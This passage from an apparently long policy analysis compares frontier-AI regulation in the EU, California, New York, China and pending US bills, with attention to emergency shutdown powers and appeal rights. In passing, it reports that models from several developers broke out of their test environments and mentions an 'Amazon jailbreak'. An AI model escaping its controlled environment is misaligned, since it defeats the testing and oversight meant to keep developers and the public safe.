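| FRONTIER Act | In committee | Yes, after public comment | Commerce Department hearing, with court review of final orders | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger developers | Private verifiers, Commerce Department |
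| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced | Partly | Petition to Homeland Security, or a federal appeals court | Systems with over $100 million in compute and $500 million in revenue | Homeland Security |

### The European Union's powers

Under the AI Act, the developer of a model that poses systemic risk must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can demand a fix, or restrict or withdraw the model, under Article 93. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

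Article 94 gives developers the same procedural rights manufacturers have under the EU's product rules. The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply. If it had begun this procedure against Fable 5 on Friday 12 June, Anthropic would have had until 26 June to respond before losing any sales. In an emergency the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

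A developer also has about two months to ask the EU's courts to annul a decision. Judges may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A judgment often takes more than a year, so a developer whose model was off the market would depend on the judges' power to suspend the decision in the meantime.

The Act also lets outsiders raise concerns with the Commission if they think it is too lenient, but they can't force it to act. Companies that build products on a model can file complaints about its developer, and a panel of independent scientists can send formal alerts about dangerous models. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States and promotes European technology companies, so it could have reasons besides safety to be lenient or strict with American developers.

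The first serious test may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by their models during testing, as had Meta. If the Commission leaves Meta out, it should explain how the incidents differ.

The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents, and a court might have to decide. Until then, the EU has the best right of appeal of any regime in force, but only in law and not yet in practice, because its enforcement powers are four months old.

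### Did industry weaken the EU's code of practice?

The AI Act states developers' duties in broad terms. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how developers can comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that large developers had too much influence over the code. They said developers had dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, while civil-society groups had much less chance to speak. Critics also objected when the third draft shortened the list of risks that every signatory must assess. Companies would have to consider large-scale discrimination, for example,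 only if they judged it relevant. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this change weakened the Act.

According to the Commission, 13 independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 participants, including small companies, academics and civil-society groups. This answers the charge that companies wrote the code themselves, but not the complaint about unequal access, since a dozen companies can still get the useful meetings when a thousand people are able to send comments.

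The separate workshops might still have been reasonable, since drafters needed to know whether developers could carry out the tests. The shorter list is also defensible, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and even quite simple software can discriminate. The critics have shown that industry had an opportunity to weaken the code and that at least one change went in the direction it wanted, but not that the companies caused the change or that it left the public worse off.

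### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. New York allows only 72 hours. Neither state can delay a model's release, so officials can't use delays to punish a company. Each state's attorney general has to persuade a judge before collecting a penalty. Both are elected, and neither answers to the president, which makes it harder for one politician to turn every regulator against the same company.

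These laws do much less to prevent weak regulation. A developer writes its own framework and can relax it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says each of the three leading developers abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments over two years, and no outside standard stopped them. A state could therefore score well on public standards, equal treatment and access to a court while requiring very little of developers.

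New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill in 2025, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum penalty to $3 million and brought the law closer to California's. Technology companies had opposed the original bill, so the change fits the pattern of corrosive capture. But Hochul could also have wanted to spare developers from following two different sets of rules, and "unreasonable risk" would have been hard to define.

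### China's registration system

Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require a security assessment and registration for public AI services that could influence public opinion. This is licensing in practice, since a company can't lawfully launch such a service until officials accept its registration, which they call a filing rather than a licence.

China's standards are more specific than many Western ones. A national standard requires companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and to get acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of those they sample. The government also publishes lists of registered services. But the standard's first category of unacceptable content is material that violates "core socialist values", which includes calls to overthrow the political system. Although the standard is public and precise, one of its main purposes is to protect the ruling party from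 criticism. Publishing a standard is therefore poor evidence of good faith unless its stated aim is proper.

A rejected company can seek administrative review or sue under China's general procedures. But the courts answer to the Communist Party, so a judge is unlikely to overturn a refusal that senior officials made for political reasons. The rules exempt companies that don't offer a service to the Chinese public, so developers can train and test models without registering.

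On 16 October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to serve foreigners through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. Under the permission rule, a company that runs its model in China could keep its foreign customers, while a rival that installs models in customers' own data centres might lose them.

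The difference has a good-faith reason, because a company can cut off a remote user but can't recall a model from a foreign data centre. As with the American chip rule of November, who gets licences will be better evidence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

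### Where the American bills stand

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes it as a 269-page discussion draft. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), they released it to get comments, and nobody had formally introduced it.

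On 23 July the same pair introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). They had developed it as part of the larger draft, according to a statement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September the legislation tracker LegiScan still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) also dates from 23 July.

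The Senate has done no better. On 29 September Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked it to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would make government review of frontier models mandatory. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that he used a procedure that any single senator can block, and that Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected. A Republican bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, had failed under the same procedure earlier that month, according to *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Neither attempt shows how a majority would have voted.

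Cruz was also negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stopped and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that one draft from Senate negotiators would have let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

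### A legal basis for CAISI

The Great American AI Act would establish CAISI by statute and authorise $100 million a year for three years. That would give its testers a mandate that didn't depend on the White House. But the commerce secretary would choose the director, and CAISI's authority would end after three years unless Congress renewed it. Because their jobs would depend on renewal, the testers would have reason to avoid offending powerful companies and politicians.

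Under the draft, information that a developer gives CAISI voluntarily would stay confidential, and no government could use it to regulate that developer. This addresses the Atlantic Council's worry that companies will stop sharing what they know if it can lead to enforcement. But if a developer told CAISI about a dangerous flaw, officials would need to get the evidence from another source before they could act on it.

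The draft's definition of catastrophic risk also had a gap. It included help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but included a cyberattack only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. It would have left out a criminal who used a model to write an attack tool, even though that danger had prompted the executive order issued two days before the draft's release. The FRONTIER Act added help with cyber weapons.

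### Stronger standards, with a way to loosen them

The FRONTIER Act would give a Commerce Department official 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, after inviting public comment. Small developers could see and criticise the rules at the same time as large developers, which they couldn't do with the White House framework.

The bill places more duties on larger developers. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish a framework and hire an outside auditor each year. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety measures are adequate. Because a developer must exceed both the revenue and spending thresholds, neither set of duties would apply to a laboratory that had spent $5 billion but had no revenue, however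 dangerous its model.

ARI complains that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. The FRONTIER Act comes close to doing so. Verifiers would report at least every six months, and the developer would have to publish a redacted version of each report and say how it would address any problems. But the bill sets no penalty for rejecting a verifier's recommendations. Unless the minimum requirements filled this gap, a developer could publish an unfavorable report, change nothing and stay within the law until the danger became imminent.

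Officials could raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds but never lower them. This would protect small firms from a regulator who wants to burden them, but every change would release some developers from the rules, even as better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less compute. An industry that wanted weaker regulation would only need to persuade one official to raise a threshold, and reversing the increase would take an act of Congress. The official would at least have to publish a reason every two years for keeping or raising the thresholds.

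### A second look at the Fable 5 shutdown

Both House bills would let officials stop a model in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act would give this power to the commerce secretary if a model poses a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, then a final one. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, but only after an incident.

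If officials had served an order under each bill on 12 June, and the developer had asked for review the same day, these dates would have applied:

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a request to lift the order | 26 June | 17 June |
| Decision after a hearing | 12 July | No hearing required |
| Access to a court | Only after a final order | Petition by 11 August |
| Latest expiry without a further order | 19 July | None |

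Fable 5 came back on 1 July, before the FRONTIER Act's deadline for a decision from the hearing, so the bill might not have shortened the shutdown. Its main benefit would have been to make officials explain themselves. The secretary would have had to describe the danger, state what would end the order, and tell Congress within three days. At the hearing, the government would have had to show Anthropic everything it relied on and prove its case. Officials could still have asked for computing power and early access to future models, but Anthropic could have pointed to the conditions stated in the order and refused.

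Anthropic's best argument, that GPT-5.5 and other models could find the same flaws, might have been weaker under the bill. The bill excludes risks from information that people can already get elsewhere, but other general-purpose AI models don't count as a source. Anthropic could have argued instead that the Amazon jailbreak was nowhere near a billion-dollar danger, which seems right on the public evidence.

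The weakest part of the FRONTIER Act's appeal process is the delay before a court can act. A judge can't review a provisional order until the secretary issues a final one. If the developer didn't ask for a hearing, a provisional order could last 45 days, and if the secretary then let it lapse, a court might never rule on it. The bill preserves constitutional challenges to the law and to the secretary's authority, but it doesn't clearly preserve a claim that a particular order was retaliation. An official with a grudge could therefore keep a model off the market for six weeks, although not twice on the same facts. The secretary would also choose who conducts the hearing.

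Final orders have better safeguards. They expire after 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding, and the Commerce Department must publish them. A federal court in Washington can set them aside as arbitrary and must schedule the case within ten days.

The Kill Switch Act gives quicker access to a court but has other faults. If the secretary doesn't answer a petition within five days, the bill treats the silence as a refusal, so a developer might never learn why its petition failed. Orders have no expiry date. Officials couldn't have used the bill against Fable 5, because nothing had yet happened that it counts as an incident. It might not cover the break-ins that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed either, since it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, so lawyers could argue about whether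 a test still qualifies once the model has got out of that environment.

### Closing the other routes

Anthropic's trouble in June came from export controls, a power that Congress had created for other purposes. To keep officials from using other powers this way, the FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only lawful way for any federal official, "including the President", to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction made on that ground. An executive order could not give companies this protection against the president, who could revoke it at any time.

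Officials could still get around the clause by giving a different reason. If they said a model posed a serious but not catastrophic risk, or that they objected to foreigners using it, they might be able to use export controls as before. The clause would not have stopped the Pentagon from excluding Anthropic as a supplier. It also protects only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with less compute could be just as capable but have no protection, leaving officials freer to restrict it informally.

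An informal request is even harder to control. The bill says an unauthorised restriction is unenforceable, but the government never claimed it could enforce its request to delay GPT-5.6. OpenAI could have refused and relied on the new procedure to protect it from a sudden order, but it would still have had to worry about government contracts and future reviews.

The FRONTIER Act would also override state rules on safety disclosures, audits and incident reports, which make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the earlier draft would have restricted state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act's override has no time limit. In exchange, state attorneys general could receive companies' reports and sue developers for breaking the federal law. But if the US attorney general sued first, no state could sue the same developer over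 the same violation while that case continued. An administration that wanted to protect a friendly company could file a weak case and leave it open. ARI would accept only a narrow override, and only if the federal rules were strong.

### Who gets the model first?

The laws in force in the EU, California and New York, and China's registration rules, don't regulate how a developer chooses its early users or require domestic companies to get a licence to buy chips. The Great American AI Act has a section on the National AI Research Resource, but the other two House bills don't mention public compute.

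The FRONTIER Act's only provision on previews lets a developer postpone its public report on a model released confidentially for security reasons, as long as the Commerce Department gets the report. The act doesn't set criteria for choosing partners, limit how long a preview can last or compensate companies that have to wait. It could even give officials more influence over who gets access, because an emergency order may apply to "particular persons or categories of persons". The secretary could therefore bar everyone except a selected group from using a model.

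If that order became final, the Commerce Department would have to publish it and give reasons, whereas the government has withheld its 28 messages clearing trusted partners. But only the developer could demand a hearing or apply to have the order lifted. A small security company left out of the group would have to persuade a judge to hear its case, probably after its competitors had been using the model for weeks.
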